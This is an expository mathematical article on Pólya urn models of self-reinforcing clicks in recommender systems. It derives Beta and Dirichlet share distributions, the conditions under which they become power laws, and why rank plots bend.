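# Pólya urn models of self-reinforcing user choices in recommendation, and the heavy-tailed rating distributions they predict

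## Clicks that make further clicks likelier: the urn and the recommender

A Pólya urn is a random process in which a ball is drawn from a jar of coloured balls and put back with another of the same colour, so that colour becomes likelier to be drawn again. Probabilists have studied the process for about a century. More recently, physicists and computer scientists have used it to model choices on music, video and shopping sites, where playing an artist today makes the site likelier to offer the same artist tomorrow. The model predicts how one person's plays spread over a catalogue and how popularity spreads over its items. Under some conditions it predicts power laws, which is much of its appeal, because play counts on real sites span several orders of magnitude.

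### What a recommender learns from

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a catalogue to show a particular user. Sites need one because nobody can browse the whole catalogue. Spotify has almost 100 million tracks and Amazon Marketplace has around 350 million products, according to *The effect of Collaborative–Filtering based Recommendation Algorithms on Opinion Polarization* (Bellina, Castellano and colleagues, 2023).

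*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a simulation study, breaks the feedback loop into steps. The system scores each item for each user, estimating how relevant the item is to that user at that moment, and shows the user the highest-scoring items. The user picks from this list, or ignores it and chooses among items they already know about. The system then adapts to what people chose, which changes the next scores.

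One common way to get the scores is collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar users chose. In the user–user version, if Ana and Ben have played mostly the same forty artists and Ben also plays a forty-first, that artist moves up Ana's list. The item–item version compares items, and counts two artists as similar when the same people play both. Both versions need only a record of who chose what.

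That record usually consists of behaviour. A music site seldom has a listener's opinion of a song, so it uses the number of times the listener played it instead. This is called implicit feedback. In the urn literature, a *rating* is therefore a count of clicks or plays rather than a star score. A play that the site queued up can count for as much as one the listener sought out, so the system's own suggestions get back into its data.

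### Three draws by hand

Each step of a Pólya urn consists of drawing a ball at random and returning it with S more balls of the same colour. *Sur la loi de Polya régissant les faits corrélatifs* (Vacek, 1932) treats two familiar procedures as cases of this rule. Setting S = 0 gives sampling with replacement, where past draws have no effect, and S = −1 gives sampling without replacement, where each draw of a colour makes that colour rarer. Reinforcement is the case S > 0, where drawing a colour makes it more likely to be drawn again.

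If S = 1 and the urn starts with one white ball and one black ball, it holds two balls at the first draw, three at the second and four at the third.

- White, white, white has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4.
- White, white, black has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12.
- White, black, white has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12.
- Black, white, white has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12.

Two white draws can occur in three orders, with a total probability of 1/4. By symmetry between the colours, one white draw and no white draws also have probability 1/4 each. So 0, 1, 2 and 3 white draws are all equally likely. Three tosses of a fair coin would give 0, 1, 2 and 3 heads with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, so reinforcement doubles the chance that all three draws are the same colour.

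Pal and Mesikepp (2025), in *Finite Markov Chains and Monte-Carlo Methods*, prove that after any number n of draws, each possible number of white draws, from 0 to n, has probability 1/(n + 1). The proof is the calculation above with letters in place of numbers. In every sequence with k white draws, the denominators are 2, 3, 4 and so on, and the numerators are the same factors in a different order, so all these sequences have the same probability.

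The distribution across many runs can be flat even though an early lead tends to last within each run. Pal and Mesikepp simulate 1,000 draws several times, and the proportion of black balls hardly moves after the first hundred or so, because one more ball among a hundred can shift it by about a percentage point at most. Each new run starts again from two balls and settles at a different proportion. Across many runs, that proportion is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

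Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, calls this random limit the remarkable property of the urn and notes that people outside probability often need a lengthy explanation of it. Researchers in other fields have repeatedly rediscovered it under names such as "lock-in". The general term is path dependence, which means that early chance events decide the long-run outcome. For other starting numbers of balls, the limit follows a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 that includes the flat one.

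### Balls into clicks

To turn the urn into a model of a user, let each colour be an item in the catalogue. The number of balls of a colour is the user's rating of that item, a draw is a click, and each click adds one ball, so S = 1. If the catalogue has M items with ratings $r_1, \dots, r_M$, the probability that the next click lands on item i is

$$\frac{r_i}{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_M}.$$

Bellina and colleagues show that their model of collaborative filtering becomes exactly this urn when each user's clicks depend only on that user's own past and the click probability is proportional to past ratings. Franchini (2025) makes a similar reduction for one user and two items in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, a review of two-colour urns.

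Every item starts with the same number of balls in the urn, called the initial weight r0, which need not be a whole number. This weight represents the site's ignorance about a new user. It must be above zero, because an item with a rating of zero would have no chance of a first click. A smaller r0 gives the first click more influence. With two items and r0 = 1, the first click raises the chosen item's share of the user's total from 1/2 to 2/3. With r0 = 0.01, it raises that share to 1.01/1.02, or about 99%, so the second click will almost certainly repeat the first.

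The urn model reduces the score, the list on the screen and the user's decision to one probability. All items start equal, so no song is better than another and no listener prefers jazz. The rule also doesn't specify whether software or habit does the reinforcing, so it could describe a person choosing from a shelf of records with no internet connection.

### Whose past steers whom

"Reinforcement" refers to two easily confused loops in this literature. In the personal loop, each user has a separate urn, and their own past clicks influence their later ones. In the crowd loop, all users draw from one urn, so everyone's past clicks influence what everyone chooses next. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) includes a pure form of each loop as a ranking rule. One rule ranks items by how often the individual user has bought them before, and the other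 ranks them by the number of interactions from all users. Collaborative filtering falls between the two because it uses other people's choices but weights them by similarity.

The loops produce different patterns in the ratings, which two quantities make visible. A user's *share* for an item is the item's rating divided by the sum of that user's ratings. An item's *popularity* is the sum of its ratings over all users. The example below shows three invented users' ratings of four items, with r0 = 1, after each user has clicked sixteen times. Shares are in brackets.

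| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 17 (0.85) | 1 (0.05) | 1 (0.05) | 1 (0.05) | 20 |
| Ben | 1 (0.05) | 15 (0.75) | 3 (0.15) | 1 (0.05) | 20 |
| Chloe | 1 (0.05) | 3 (0.15) | 15 (0.75) | 1 (0.05) | 20 |
| Popularity | 19 | 19 | 19 | 3 | 60 |

Each user has a favourite item that holds at least three quarters of their total weight, yet three items are equally popular. Nobody has clicked on item 4, so its popularity of 3 is all initial weight. The personal loop produces roughly this pattern, because early accidents differ between users and cancel out when the weights are added up across users. If Ben and Chloe had made the same clicks as Ana, every user would still have one favourite, but the popularities would be 51, 3, 3 and 3. Neither a lopsided distribution of shares nor a lopsided distribution of popularity is therefore evidence of the other.

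### Power laws and tails

A quantity x follows a power law when its frequency is proportional to a fixed power of x, as in $f(x) = Cx^{-\gamma}$. Doubling x then divides the frequency by $2^{\gamma}$, whatever the value of x. Taking logarithms gives $\log f = \log C - \gamma \log x$, so the plot is a straight line of slope −γ when both axes are logarithmic.

When γ = 1, which is common for shares, each tenfold range holds the same number of items. A listener whose shares followed this pattern would have equal numbers of artists that each account for 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10%, and 10% to 100% of their plays. With an exponential curve, by contrast, frequency falls by a fixed factor each time a fixed amount is *added* to x, so values ten or a hundred times the typical one practically never occur.

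"Heavy-tailed" is a looser term. In probability theory it means that very large values get rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve. Popularity can have such a tail, at least until the finite number of users and clicks cuts it off, but a share cannot because it never exceeds 1, even if its plot looks straight below that. Papers on recommendation often use the phrase for anything spread over several orders of magnitude. The "long tail" of online retail refers to the other end of the scale, where many items each sell very little.

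### From contagion to tags

George Pólya and F. Eggenberger published their urn in 1923 as a model of contagious disease. The statistician Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz had shown that the Poisson law, the standard formula for counts of rare independent events, was useful in practice but failed for contagious diseases. One case makes another more likely, so the counts vary more than the law predicts. By Vacek's account, Bortkiewicz built a scheme to demonstrate this, but it was too artificial to yield a usable formula, and Pólya solved the problem with the urn. Later writers also trace the urn to Pólya's *Sur quelques points de la théorie des probabilités* (1930). According to *Re-inventing Willis*, Andrei Markov was already studying the two-ball version in 1907 to find out what happens to the law of large numbers when draws depend on one another.

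Golder and Huberman made an early online use of Pólya's urn in *The Structure of Collaborative Tagging Systems*, which studied tags, the freely chosen keywords that people attach to web pages, on the bookmarking site Delicious. In June 2005 they collected the histories of 212 popular pages, 19,422 bookmarks in all. After a page's first hundred or so bookmarks, each tag usually made up a nearly fixed fraction of all the tags on that page. In their urn explanation, the page is the urn, the tags are the colours, and Delicious reinforced popular tags by showing each new user the ones that earlier users had applied most. This is the crowd loop, with one urn per page and many people drawing from it.

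*Tracking User Attention in Collaborative Tagging Communities* (2007) criticised the study for relying on only four days of tracked activity. That seems unfair, because four days is how long the collection took, and the histories run back to each page's first bookmark. A more serious problem is that the settling of tag fractions is weak evidence of reinforcement, since fractions also settle in a long series of draws from fixed probabilities. A second run of the urn would settle at different fractions, but this can't be tested on a web page, which has only one history. Golder and Huberman saw part of the difficulty themselves. The stable pattern held even for less common tags, which the site did not display, so they offered shared knowledge among users as a second cause.

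Later work strengthened the doubt. *Semantic Stability in Social Tagging Streams* (2013) simulated taggers who mixed urn-style imitation with background knowledge, and found that a stream with no imitation settled only slightly more slowly than one with the imitation parameter at 0.7. In *The Role of Tag Suggestions in Folksonomies*, Bollen and Halpin had people tag 11 websites, either with seven suggested tags in view or with none. Power laws appeared in both conditions, though the suggestions compressed the top of the curve and shortened its tail of rare tags.

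Bollen and Halpin also credit Golder and Huberman with proposing the urn as the simplest model that yields a power law, although the passage in question is about stable proportions. The three draws worked above show that the urn need not yield a power law, since starting with one ball of each colour makes every count equally likely. It remains to ask what spread of shares the rule predicts when a user faces thousands of items instead of two, which initial weights make that spread a power law, and whether people on real sites choose by the urn's rule or only produce counts that look as though they did.

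## One user and many items: how the urn leads to a Beta distribution

With M items of initial weight r0, a user's ratings sum to t + M r0 after t clicks. Under the urn rule, the next click therefore lands on item i with probability

$$\frac{r_i}{t + M r_0}.$$

This rule determines the probability of every possible click history, and therefore where a user's shares end up and how much those shares vary between users.

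### The order of the clicks drops out

In the urn that starts with two balls, every order of the same draws has the same probability. This is also true for any number of items and any initial weight. Consider a history of n clicks in which item i receives $k_i$ of them. The denominators are M r0, M r0 + 1 and so on up to M r0 + n − 1, whatever the user clicks on. Item i contributes a numerator of r0 at its first click, r0 + 1 at its second, and r0 + $k_i$ − 1 at its last, whenever those clicks happen. Writing $a^{(k)}$ for the product a(a + 1)⋯(a + k − 1), with $a^{(0)} = 1$, the probability of the history is

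$$\frac{r_0^{(k_1)}\, r_0^{(k_2)} \cdots r_0^{(k_M)}}{(M r_0)^{(n)}}.$$

This formula depends only on the counts, so reordering the clicks doesn't change their probability. Such a sequence is called exchangeable. If we don't know the earlier clicks, the thousandth click has the same 1/M chance of landing on a given item as the first. Any two clicks also have the same joint probabilities as the first two.

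Pemantle remarks that exchangeability here "appears to be a stroke of luck", and it would fail if the click probability were proportional to the square of the rating. With two items, A and B, and r0 = 1, the sequence A, A, B would have probability 1/2 × 4/5 × 1/10 = 1/25, while A, B, A would have probability 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/2 = 1/20. The denominators no longer match because the sum of the squared ratings depends on which items the user has clicked on.

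### Why each share settles

Let x be an item's current share and T = t + M r0 the sum of the user's ratings, so that the item's rating is xT. With probability x the user clicks on the item, and its share rises to (xT + 1)/(T + 1). With probability 1 − x the user clicks on something else, and the share falls to xT/(T + 1). The expected share after the click is

$$x\,\frac{xT+1}{T+1} + (1-x)\,\frac{xT}{T+1} = \frac{xT + x}{T+1} = x.$$

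An item's share of the weight is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. This holds even though each click makes further clicks on the same item more likely. An item with 30% of the weight gets 30% of the new clicks on average, which is just enough to keep its share at 30%. Bellina and colleagues state the martingale property only for large times in their many-user model, but for a single user it holds exactly from the first click.

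A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges to some limit with probability 1, by a standard theorem. Intuitively, a click can move a share by at most 1/(T + 1), and these steps shrink fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, so their random ups and downs can't keep producing large swings.

Nothing in this argument favours one limit over another, so different users can settle at different shares. This depends on the exact rule. Bernard Friedman's urn also adds a few balls of the colour that was *not* drawn, and Pemantle points out that even with 1,000 balls added of the drawn colour and 1 of the other, the proportion always converges to one half. In principle, then, adding even a little weight to the other items would eliminate path dependence, but this could take far more plays than any listener could make. By the growth rate that Pemantle gives for the gap between the two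 colours, the difference in their proportions shrinks roughly as $n^{-0.002}$, so halving it takes about 10<sup>150</sup> times as many draws.

### From counts to a curve

To find the distribution of the limit, pick one item and lump all the others together. The chance of clicking on one of the others is the sum of their ratings divided by T, so the lump behaves like a single item with initial weight (M − 1)r0. Write a for r0 and b for (M − 1)r0. The user can arrange k clicks on the chosen item among n clicks in $\binom{n}{k}$ orders, all equally likely, so the probability of exactly k such clicks is

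$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\frac{a^{(k)}\, b^{(n-k)}}{(a+b)^{(n)}} = \frac{a^{(k)}}{k!}\cdot\frac{b^{(n-k)}}{(n-k)!}\cdot\frac{n!}{(a+b)^{(n)}}.$$

This is the beta-binomial distribution, and it is exact for every n. With a = b = 1 it reduces to 1/(n + 1), the uniform distribution for an urn that starts with two balls.

For large k, the factor $a^{(k)}/k!$ behaves like a power of k. Increasing k by one multiplies the factor by (a + k)/(k + 1), which is about 1 + (a − 1)/k, and increasing k by one multiplies $k^{a-1}$ by about the same amount. So the factor grows in proportion to $k^{a-1}$. Treating the other two factors in the same way and setting x = k/n gives

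$$P(k) \approx \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{x^{a-1}(1-x)^{b-1}}{B(a,b)},$$

where B(a, b) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The possible values of x are spaced 1/n apart, so the remaining fraction is the probability density of x. It is the density of the Beta distribution with parameters a and b. The initial weight adds a fixed amount to each rating, which makes no difference to the share in the long run. One item's share therefore follows

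$$\text{Beta}\big(r_0,\ (M-1)r_0\big), \qquad f(x) \propto x^{r_0-1}(1-x)^{(M-1)r_0-1}.$$

The same calculation without the lumping gives the joint distribution of all M shares. This is a Dirichlet distribution with every parameter equal to r0, and its density is proportional to $x_1^{r_0-1}x_2^{r_0-1}\cdots x_M^{r_0-1}$ over all sets of shares that sum to 1. *On The Dirichlet Distribution* (Lin, 2016) derives the same distribution without an urn, by drawing M independent numbers from a gamma distribution with shape parameter r0 and dividing each by their sum. A simulation can use this method to produce a user's final shares in one step.

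Exchangeability also gives a second description of the clicks. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, the urn's click histories have exactly the same probabilities as histories made by drawing a set of shares once from the Dirichlet distribution, then making every click an independent draw with those shares as fixed probabilities. Pal and Mesikepp prove this by direct integration for the urn that starts with one ball of each of two colours. The second description involves no reinforcement, which makes reinforcement hard to detect in click data.

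### Adding more is the same as starting with less

Now let each click add S units instead of one. After n clicks, $k_i$ of them on item i, the next click lands on item i with probability

$$\frac{r_0 + S k_i}{M r_0 + S n} = \frac{r_0/S + k_i}{M r_0/S + n}.$$

The right-hand side is the original rule with an initial weight of r0/S. The M shares therefore follow a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to r0/S, and a single share follows Beta(r0/S, (M − 1)r0/S). *Stein's method for the Beta distribution and the Pólya-Eggenberger Urn* (Goldstein and Reinert, 2012) states the two-colour result in this form, dividing each colour's starting number of balls by the number added per draw. Franchini does the same for a model of football passes, in which every possible pass between two players starts with weight 1 and gains a fixed amount each time the team plays it.

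The model depends on the initial weight and the strength of reinforcement only through their ratio, r0/S, so doubling both has no observable effect. A paper that reports strong reinforcement and one that reports a small initial weight may therefore be describing the same behaviour.

The equivalence also lets us interpret fractional balls. Starting with r0 = 0.1 balls per item and adding S = 1 at each draw gives the same probabilities as starting with one ball per item and adding ten. The formulas don't require whole balls, since they use only ratios of weights, and Pemantle's statement of the Beta limit covers any positive starting amounts. Bellina and colleagues usually set r0 = 1/(M − 1), which for 500 items is equivalent to starting with one ball per item and adding 499 at every click. From here on, we set S = 1.

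### How often two clicks match

Every item has the same expected share, 1/M, because all of them start equal. Lin's formula for the variance of a Dirichlet share becomes, with equal parameters,

$$\text{Var}(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{M}\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)}{M r_0 + 1}.$$

The numerator is the variance the share would have if each user gave every click to one randomly chosen item. The denominator is the factor by which the total initial weight, M r0, reduces that variance. When M r0 is close to zero, almost every user sticks to one item, and when it is very large, every user spreads their clicks nearly evenly.

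An easier quantity to picture is the chance that two of a user's clicks land on the same item. Whatever the first click lands on, that item now has a rating of r0 + 1 out of a total of M r0 + 1. The second click therefore matches the first with probability

$$\frac{r_0 + 1}{M r_0 + 1}.$$

Because the clicks are exchangeable, the third click has this same chance of matching the three-thousandth. This chance equals the expected sum of the squares of the user's final shares, which agrees with Lin's formula for the second moment.

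If a user divided their clicks evenly among K items and ignored the rest, two clicks would match with probability 1/K. The inverse of the match probability is therefore an effective number of items,

$$K = \frac{M r_0 + 1}{r_0 + 1}.$$

K runs from 1, when r0 is tiny, up to M, when r0 is huge. Solving for the initial weight gives r0 = (K − 1)/(M − K). Suppose a catalogue has 500 artists, and two plays picked at random from the same listener's history are of the same artist one time in 25, averaged over many listeners. Then K = 25, and if the urn were the right model, r0 would be 24/475, or about 0.05.

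The formula averages the match rate over users and then inverts the average. Calculating an effective number for each user and then averaging those numbers gives a larger answer. With two items and r0 = 1, the result is about 1.57 instead of 1.5.

### Two items, then five hundred

With two items the share of either one follows Beta(r0, r0), and the initial weight changes the shape of the curve completely.

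| | r0 = 0.1 | r0 = 1 | r0 = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the distribution | U-shaped | flat | peaked at 1/2 |
| Standard deviation of a share | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Chance that two clicks match | 92% | 67% | 52% |
| Effective number of items | 1.09 | 1.5 | 1.91 |
| Users with over 90% of clicks on one item | 81% | 20% | under 0.001% |

When r0 = 0.1, most users end up choosing one item almost every time, and about half of them settle on each item. The average share is still 1/2, but hardly any users have a share near that. When r0 = 10, the first click only raises the chosen item's probability from 10/20 to 11/21, and most users stay fairly close to an even split.

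The U shape also arises without reinforcement. At r0 = 1/2 the curve is the arcsine law, and Goldstein and Reinert note that this law also describes the fraction of a long game of fair coin tosses that one player spends in the lead. The most common games are those in which one player leads nearly all the time, although most people expect the players to share the lead about equally.

With three items, each user's shares can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents a 100% share for one item. Lin plots 1,000 random points for several parameter values. The points gather at the edges when all three parameters are 0.1, cover the triangle evenly when all three are 1, and cluster around the centre when all three are 20.

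When r0 = 1 in a large catalogue of M = 500 items, all sets of 500 shares are still equally likely, but the distribution of a single item's share is far from flat. The share follows Beta(1, 499), with density $499(1-x)^{498}$, and exceeds c with probability $(1-c)^{499}$. Its mean is 0.2% and its standard deviation is also about 0.2%. A typical user has only about three items above 1%, and the favourite averages about 1.4% of clicks. The effective number of items is 501/2, or about half the catalogue.

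The number of items above a given share halves with every further 0.14 percentage points, so the curve is close to an exponential, with far less spread than a power law. It doesn't look much like a listener with a few favourite artists and hundreds they have barely tried. The same rule gave 20% of users a near-total favourite when there were two items, but the total initial weight is now 500 instead of 2 and takes hundreds of clicks to outweigh.

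### How early clicks decide the outcome

The total initial weight also sets the pace at which users drift apart. Before anyone clicks, all users have identical shares. After n clicks, the variance of a share across users has reached a fraction

$$\frac{n}{n + M r_0}$$

of its final value. Half the eventual variation between users is therefore in place after M r0 clicks. With two items and r0 = 0.1, M r0 is only 0.2, and the first click alone produces 83% of the final variance. With r0 = 10 it takes 20 clicks to get halfway, and with 500 items and r0 = 1 it takes 500.

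At any point, the rest of an individual user's process is an urn whose initial weights are the user's current ratings. If an item now has share x and the ratings sum to T, its final share follows Beta(xT, (1 − x)T), with mean x and variance x(1 − x)/(T + 1). For two items with r0 = 1 and a share near one half, the standard deviation of the remaining movement is about five percentage points after 100 clicks and about half a point after 10,000. Pal and Mesikepp describe simulated runs as settling after a hundred or so draws, but a share near one half typically still moves by about five percentage points after that.

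Small shares take longer to settle in relative terms. For an item with a small share, the standard deviation of the change still to come, as a fraction of the current share, is roughly one over the square root of the item's rating. An artist with a rating of 100 might gain or lose about 10% of its share, while one with a rating of 4 might gain or lose half. A listener's favourites are therefore fairly stable while the order of the rarely played artists is still mostly due to chance.

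The distribution of shares across users converges faster than each user's own share. Goldstein and Reinert study the fraction of draws going to one colour after n draws, and measure how far its distribution is from the Beta limit. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. They prove that this distance shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, and that no better rate is possible in general. An individual user's remaining movement shrinks only as 1/√n. Late changes partly cancel because some users' shares rise while others fall, so a histogram of shares can look stable while individual shares are still changing.

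Bellina and colleagues use the effect of the first click to decide how the initial weight r0 should depend on the catalogue size M. That click raises the chosen item's share of the user's total weight by (1 − 1/M)/(M r0 + 1). If r0 stays at 1 while the catalogue grows, this increase approaches zero. With 500 items, for example, the share goes from 0.2% to 0.4%. If r0 shrinks faster than 1/M, the chosen item ends up with almost all the weight after one click, and the user hardly explores. Their appendix swaps these two cases but correctly concludes that r0 has to fall in proportion to 1/M for the first click to matter about as much in a catalogue of 500,000 items as in one of 500. With their choice of r0 = 1/(M − 1), the first click gives the chosen item about half of the total weight, however large the catalogue is.

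## When the Beta distribution is a power law

The initial weight r0 = 1/(M − 1) keeps the effect of the first click steady as the catalogue grows. It is also the only initial weight that makes the distribution of a share an exact power law. Bellina and colleagues consider this case important because they think it describes users who get personal recommendations and still explore the catalogue.

### The condition b = 1

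The density of Beta(a, b) is proportional to $x^{a-1}(1-x)^{b-1}$. The factor $(1-x)^{b-1}$ equals 1 for every x when b = 1, and is not a power of x otherwise. So the Beta distribution is a pure power law only when b = 1.

For an item in the urn, b is (M − 1)r0, the combined initial weight of all the other items. The condition b = 1 therefore means that the other items together start with the weight of a single click, so r0 = 1/(M − 1).

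The constant in front follows from the requirement that the total probability is 1. The integral of $x^{a-1}$ from 0 to 1 is 1/a, so the constant must be a, which here equals r0:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{M-1}\,x^{-(M-2)/(M-1)}.$$

Pemantle gives the constant for any Beta distribution as Γ(a + b)/(Γ(a)Γ(b)), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-whole numbers. When b = 1, the constant also equals a. Bellina and colleagues print the ratio upside down, so their constant is M − 1. With 500 items, their density would integrate to about 249,000 instead of 1. The error doesn't affect their argument, which uses only the slope.

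The exponent depends on the size of the catalogue. It is 0 for two items, which gives the flat distribution again, −1/2 for three, −8/9 for ten and −498/499 for 500. It can never reach −1, because the area under 1/x between 0 and 1 is infinite. Across four powers of ten, lines with exponents −498/499 and −1 differ by less than 2%, which is invisible in practice.

Integrating the density gives the probability that an item's share exceeds c, which is $1 - c^{1/(M-1)}$. Multiplying by M gives the expected number of such items per user. For M = 500:

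- 2.3 items end above 10% of the user's clicks.
- 4.6 items end above 1%.
- 6.9 items end above 0.1%.

Each further tenfold range adds about 2.3 items because the exponent is close to −1. The remaining items, about 493 of them, together receive about 0.1% of the clicks. The effective number of items, calculated from the probability that two clicks land on the same item, is (2M − 1)/M, or 1.998.

### A second peak or a cutoff

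If r0 is smaller than 1/(M − 1), then b is below 1 and the exponent of (1 − x) is negative, so the density rises without limit as x approaches either 0 or 1. With 500 items and r0 = 0.0002, b is about 0.1, and the density falls until a share of roughly 53% and then rises. The second peak consists of items with nearly all of a user's clicks, and about 80% of users have an item with more than 90% of their clicks. The peak can still look minor on a histogram of all shares, since at most one of a user's 500 items can be in it.

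If r0 is larger than 1/(M − 1), then b is above 1 and the density falls to zero at x = 1. Bellina and colleagues describe this as a power law with an exponential cutoff. That is accurate when b is large, because $(1-x)^{b-1}$ is then close to $e^{-(b-1)x}$, and shares much above 1/(b − 1) become rare. With r0 = 0.02, b is about 10 and the cutoff sets in at around 11%. With r0 = 1, it sets in at 0.2%, the mean share, which is why the curve for that case is almost exponential. The description is inaccurate when b is only slightly above 1. At b = 2, for example, the power law is multiplied by 1 − x, which declines linearly and halves the density at a share of 50%.

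### Why r0 has to shrink as the catalogue grows

The shape of the distribution at high shares depends on (M − 1)r0, which in a large catalogue is almost the same as the total initial weight, θ = M r0. The effective number of items is (θ + 1)/(r0 + 1), or about θ + 1 when r0 is small.

To keep θ fixed as M grows, r0 has to fall in proportion to 1/M. Bellina and colleagues reached this conclusion from the effect of the first click. The table gives the effective number of items when r0 falls more slowly than 1/M, at the same rate, and faster.

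| Initial weight r0 | M = 500 | M = 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $M^{-1/2}$ | 22.4 | 707 |
| 1/(M − 1) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| $M^{-3/2}$ | 1.04 | 1.001 |

As the catalogue grows, users spread their clicks more widely under the first rule, increasingly concentrate them on a single item under the last, and behave the same only under the 1/M rule.

This argument establishes what a theorist must do to compare catalogues of different sizes, but not that real sites behave that way. If a music service adds a million songs, the urn model doesn't determine whether a new listener becomes more willing to try something unfamiliar. With a fixed r0, the listener would become much more willing. For example, r0 = 0.01 gives an effective number of about 6 in a catalogue of 500 and about 4,950 in a catalogue of 500,000. The same issue arises when a researcher keeps only the most-played artists in a dataset, because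 the researcher then chooses M, and a value of r0 fitted to one cut of the data won't carry over to another.

### Infinitely many items

With θ fixed, we can let the number of items go to infinity. The expected number of items with a share near x is M times the density of one share, and with r0 = θ/M this is

$$M f(x) = \frac{M}{B(r_0,\ \theta - r_0)}\;x^{r_0-1}(1-x)^{\theta-r_0-1}.$$

As r0 approaches zero, the constant B(r0, θ − r0) behaves like 1/r0, because nearly all of the integral that defines it comes from very small x. The fraction in front therefore tends to M r0 = θ, and the whole expression tends to

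$$\frac{\theta\,(1-x)^{\theta-1}}{x}.$$

Integrating this between two shares gives the expected number of a user's items whose shares fall between them. Handa (2009), in *The two-parameter Poisson-Dirichlet point process*, proves a generalization of this formula and credits the original to Watterson, who derived it for population genetics. The formula comes from the Poisson–Dirichlet distribution, introduced by John Kingman, which describes a user's shares in order of size, largest first. The ordering is necessary because the share of any particular item tends to zero as the catalogue grows. *Random Partitioning Problems Involving Poisson Point Processes On The Interval* also attributes this point to Kingman. Handa quotes Kingman as calling the distribution "rather less than user-friendly", but the expected numbers above are easy to work with.

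The clicks themselves also have a simple description in this limit. Suppose the user has made n clicks on D different items. An item with k clicks attracts the next one with probability (k + r0)/(n + θ), which tends to k/(n + θ). The next click goes to an item the user has never tried with probability

$$\frac{(M-D)\,r_0}{n+\theta} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\theta}{n+\theta}.$$

*On the Golomb-Dickman constant under Ewens sampling* (Mendonça and Negret, 2026) describes this model, the Hoppe urn, as containing one black ball of weight θ. Drawing the black ball introduces a new colour, and drawing any other ball adds one more of that ball's colour. Fred Hoppe devised the urn to model how many variants of a gene appear in a sample, where drawing the black ball represents a mutation. Here, it represents a site's user trying something new.

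The table shows what three values of θ mean for a user. The first row comes from Mendonça and Negret, and the others follow from the formulas above.

| | θ = 0.1 | θ = 1 | θ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the favourite | 94% | 62% | 19% |
| Users with over half their clicks on one item | 99% | 69% | 0.2% |
| Items above 1% of clicks | 1.4 | 4.6 | 18.6 |
| Different items tried in 1,000 clicks | 1.7 | 7.5 | 46.7 |
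| Effective number of items | 1.1 | 2 | 11 |

At θ = 1, the second row can be checked by hand. No user can have two items that each take more than half of their clicks, so the expected number of such items is also the probability of having one. That number is the integral of 1/x from 1/2 to 1, which is ln 2, or 0.69. By the same reasoning, the median favourite takes $e^{-1/2}$, or 61%, of the clicks. Mendonça and Negret calculate that the average favourite's share falls to half when θ reaches about 1.78.

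### Where the slope of −1 comes from

These users behave very differently, but their shares have nearly the same slope on a doubly logarithmic plot, except at the top. Differentiating the logarithm of the expected number gives the slope at share x as

$$-1 - (\theta-1)\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

At a share of 1%, the slope is −0.99 for θ = 0.1, −1 for θ = 1 and −1.09 for θ = 10. At a share of 50%, the slopes for the same values of θ are −0.1, −1 and −10. So the exponent near −1 comes from spreading a fixed initial weight over many items, and the size of that weight noticeably affects the slope only among a user's most-clicked items.

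This makes a power law weaker evidence. If a plot of shares between 0.01% and 1% is a straight line with slope −1, the data fit θ = 0.1 about as well as θ = 10. The exact condition r0 = 1/(M − 1) makes a visible difference only in roughly the top tenfold range. The height of the line is more informative than its slope, because each tenfold range of small shares holds about 2.3θ items.

One user's history contains too few items to show the straight line. At θ = 1 there are only two or three items in each tenfold range of shares, so the line appears when a researcher pools many users, as Bellina and colleagues do in their simulation with 1,000 users and 500 items. The number of clicks also limits the range, since after 1,000 clicks the smallest share a clicked item can have is about 0.1%.

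### Why the rank plot bends

Researchers often plot popularity or word counts by rank, with the largest first. In the best-known pattern, Zipf's law, size is proportional to a power of rank, so the plot is a straight line on log-log axes. With the classic exponent of −1, the second most common word in a text appears half as often as the most common one, and the tenth appears a tenth as often.

At θ = 1, a user's shares average 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... in the order the user discovers the items, so they don't follow Zipf's law even though their density is a power law. After the first click, the chosen item has weight 1 + r0 and the others have θ − r0 between them. As M grows, this becomes an urn with weight 1 against weight θ, which *Recent progress in coalescent theory* (2009) describes as one red ball and θ black ones. The first item's final share therefore follows Beta(1, θ), which at θ = 1 is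 uniform with an average of one half. The clicks that go elsewhere behave like a fresh urn of the same type, so each later item takes on average half of what the earlier ones left.

If we sort the items by size instead, the top four average 62%, 21%, 9% and 4%, and later shares continue to roughly halve. The shares fall geometrically, by about the same factor at each rank, while a power law falls by the same factor each time the rank doubles. On log-log axes, the rank plot therefore curves downwards increasingly steeply.

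The two plots can differ because −1 is a borderline exponent. If the number of items with size near x is proportional to $x^{-\gamma}$ and γ is above 1, then the number of items larger than x, which is the rank R of an item of size x, is proportional to $x^{-(\gamma-1)}$. Size is therefore also a power law in rank, with x proportional to $R^{-1/(\gamma-1)}$. As γ falls towards 1, the rank plot gets steeper without limit. At γ = 1, the number of items larger than x is ln(1/x), so $x = e^{-R}$. The tenth item then has a share of about 0.005%, whereas Zipf's law would give it a tenth of the most popular item's share.

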